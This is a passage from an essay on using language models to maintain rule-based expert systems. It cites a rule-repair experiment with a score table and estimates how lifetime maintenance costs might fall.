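Cheaper maintenance would increase the saving, and it would matter most for a system like XCON, where half the rules changed every year. There are good reasons to expect language models to make maintenance cheaper. A model doesn't need three months to learn OPS5, and it can read a new regulation, find the rules that depend on it and draft replacements within minutes.

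The best measurement comes from *RuleChef* (2026), a system in which a language model writes readable rules for finding names, dates and other items in text. Its developers inspected the rules and found three faults. One rule, for example, treated case numbers such as 1432/03 as quantities. They wrote one sentence of feedback about each fault, and the model revised the rules in 92 seconds. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and reward a rule both for finding the right items and for leaving others alone:

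| Type of item | Feedback given? | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | yes | 5.7 | 35.6 |
| Codes | yes | 45.4 | 48.8 |
| People | yes | 53.4 | 54.0 |
| Dates and times | no | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| A fifth category | no | 40.4 | 37.7 |

The repair was fast and greatly improved the rule for quantities, although that rule still worked badly. The other two gains were small. The score for the fifth category fell by 2.7 points even though nobody had asked for a change there, a problem XCON's maintainers knew well. The 92 seconds also don't include the time people spent reading the rules and working out what was wrong with them.

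This experiment corrected faults in existing rules, which is easier to study than a change in the outside world. For changes in policy, Datla and colleagues say that users can run their pipeline again on the new version of a document, but they didn't test this. A fresh run might express many unchanged requirements differently, and a reviewer would have to read all of them again. A solver could reduce that work by comparing the old and new versions and showing only the rules whose meaning had changed, as Amrollahi and colleagues did with their repeated translations. Both versions would have to be in full logic and use the same vocabulary.

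*PolicyGuard* takes a more cautious approach, in which a reviewer first determines whether an error lies in a question put to the language model, in the way a rule combines the answers, or in the interpretation of one particular contract. The reviewer then makes the narrowest correction that will fix it. This leaves most of the rules unchanged, so there is less to recheck, but the review still requires a person who understands the contract.

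A model has to be told that a rule has changed before it can update it. Software can monitor new regulations because they are public. But at AT&T, some product constraints came from the marketing department, and claims clerks at British Coal had to follow changes in solicitors' tactics. Maintaining rules like these starts with eliciting the changes from the people who know about them.

The invented budget listed maintenance as a single item, but each change to a rule involves some elicitation, encoding and checking. Suppose that maintenance makes up 80% of a system's lifetime cost, and that construction and maintenance each divide as before, with 30 parts for elicitation, 30 for encoding and 20 for checking. If models make encoding 20 times cheaper and halve the cost of elicitation, but only during construction, the lifetime cost falls from 100 to about 89. If the same savings apply to every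 later change, it falls to about 46, and checking makes up more than half of that.
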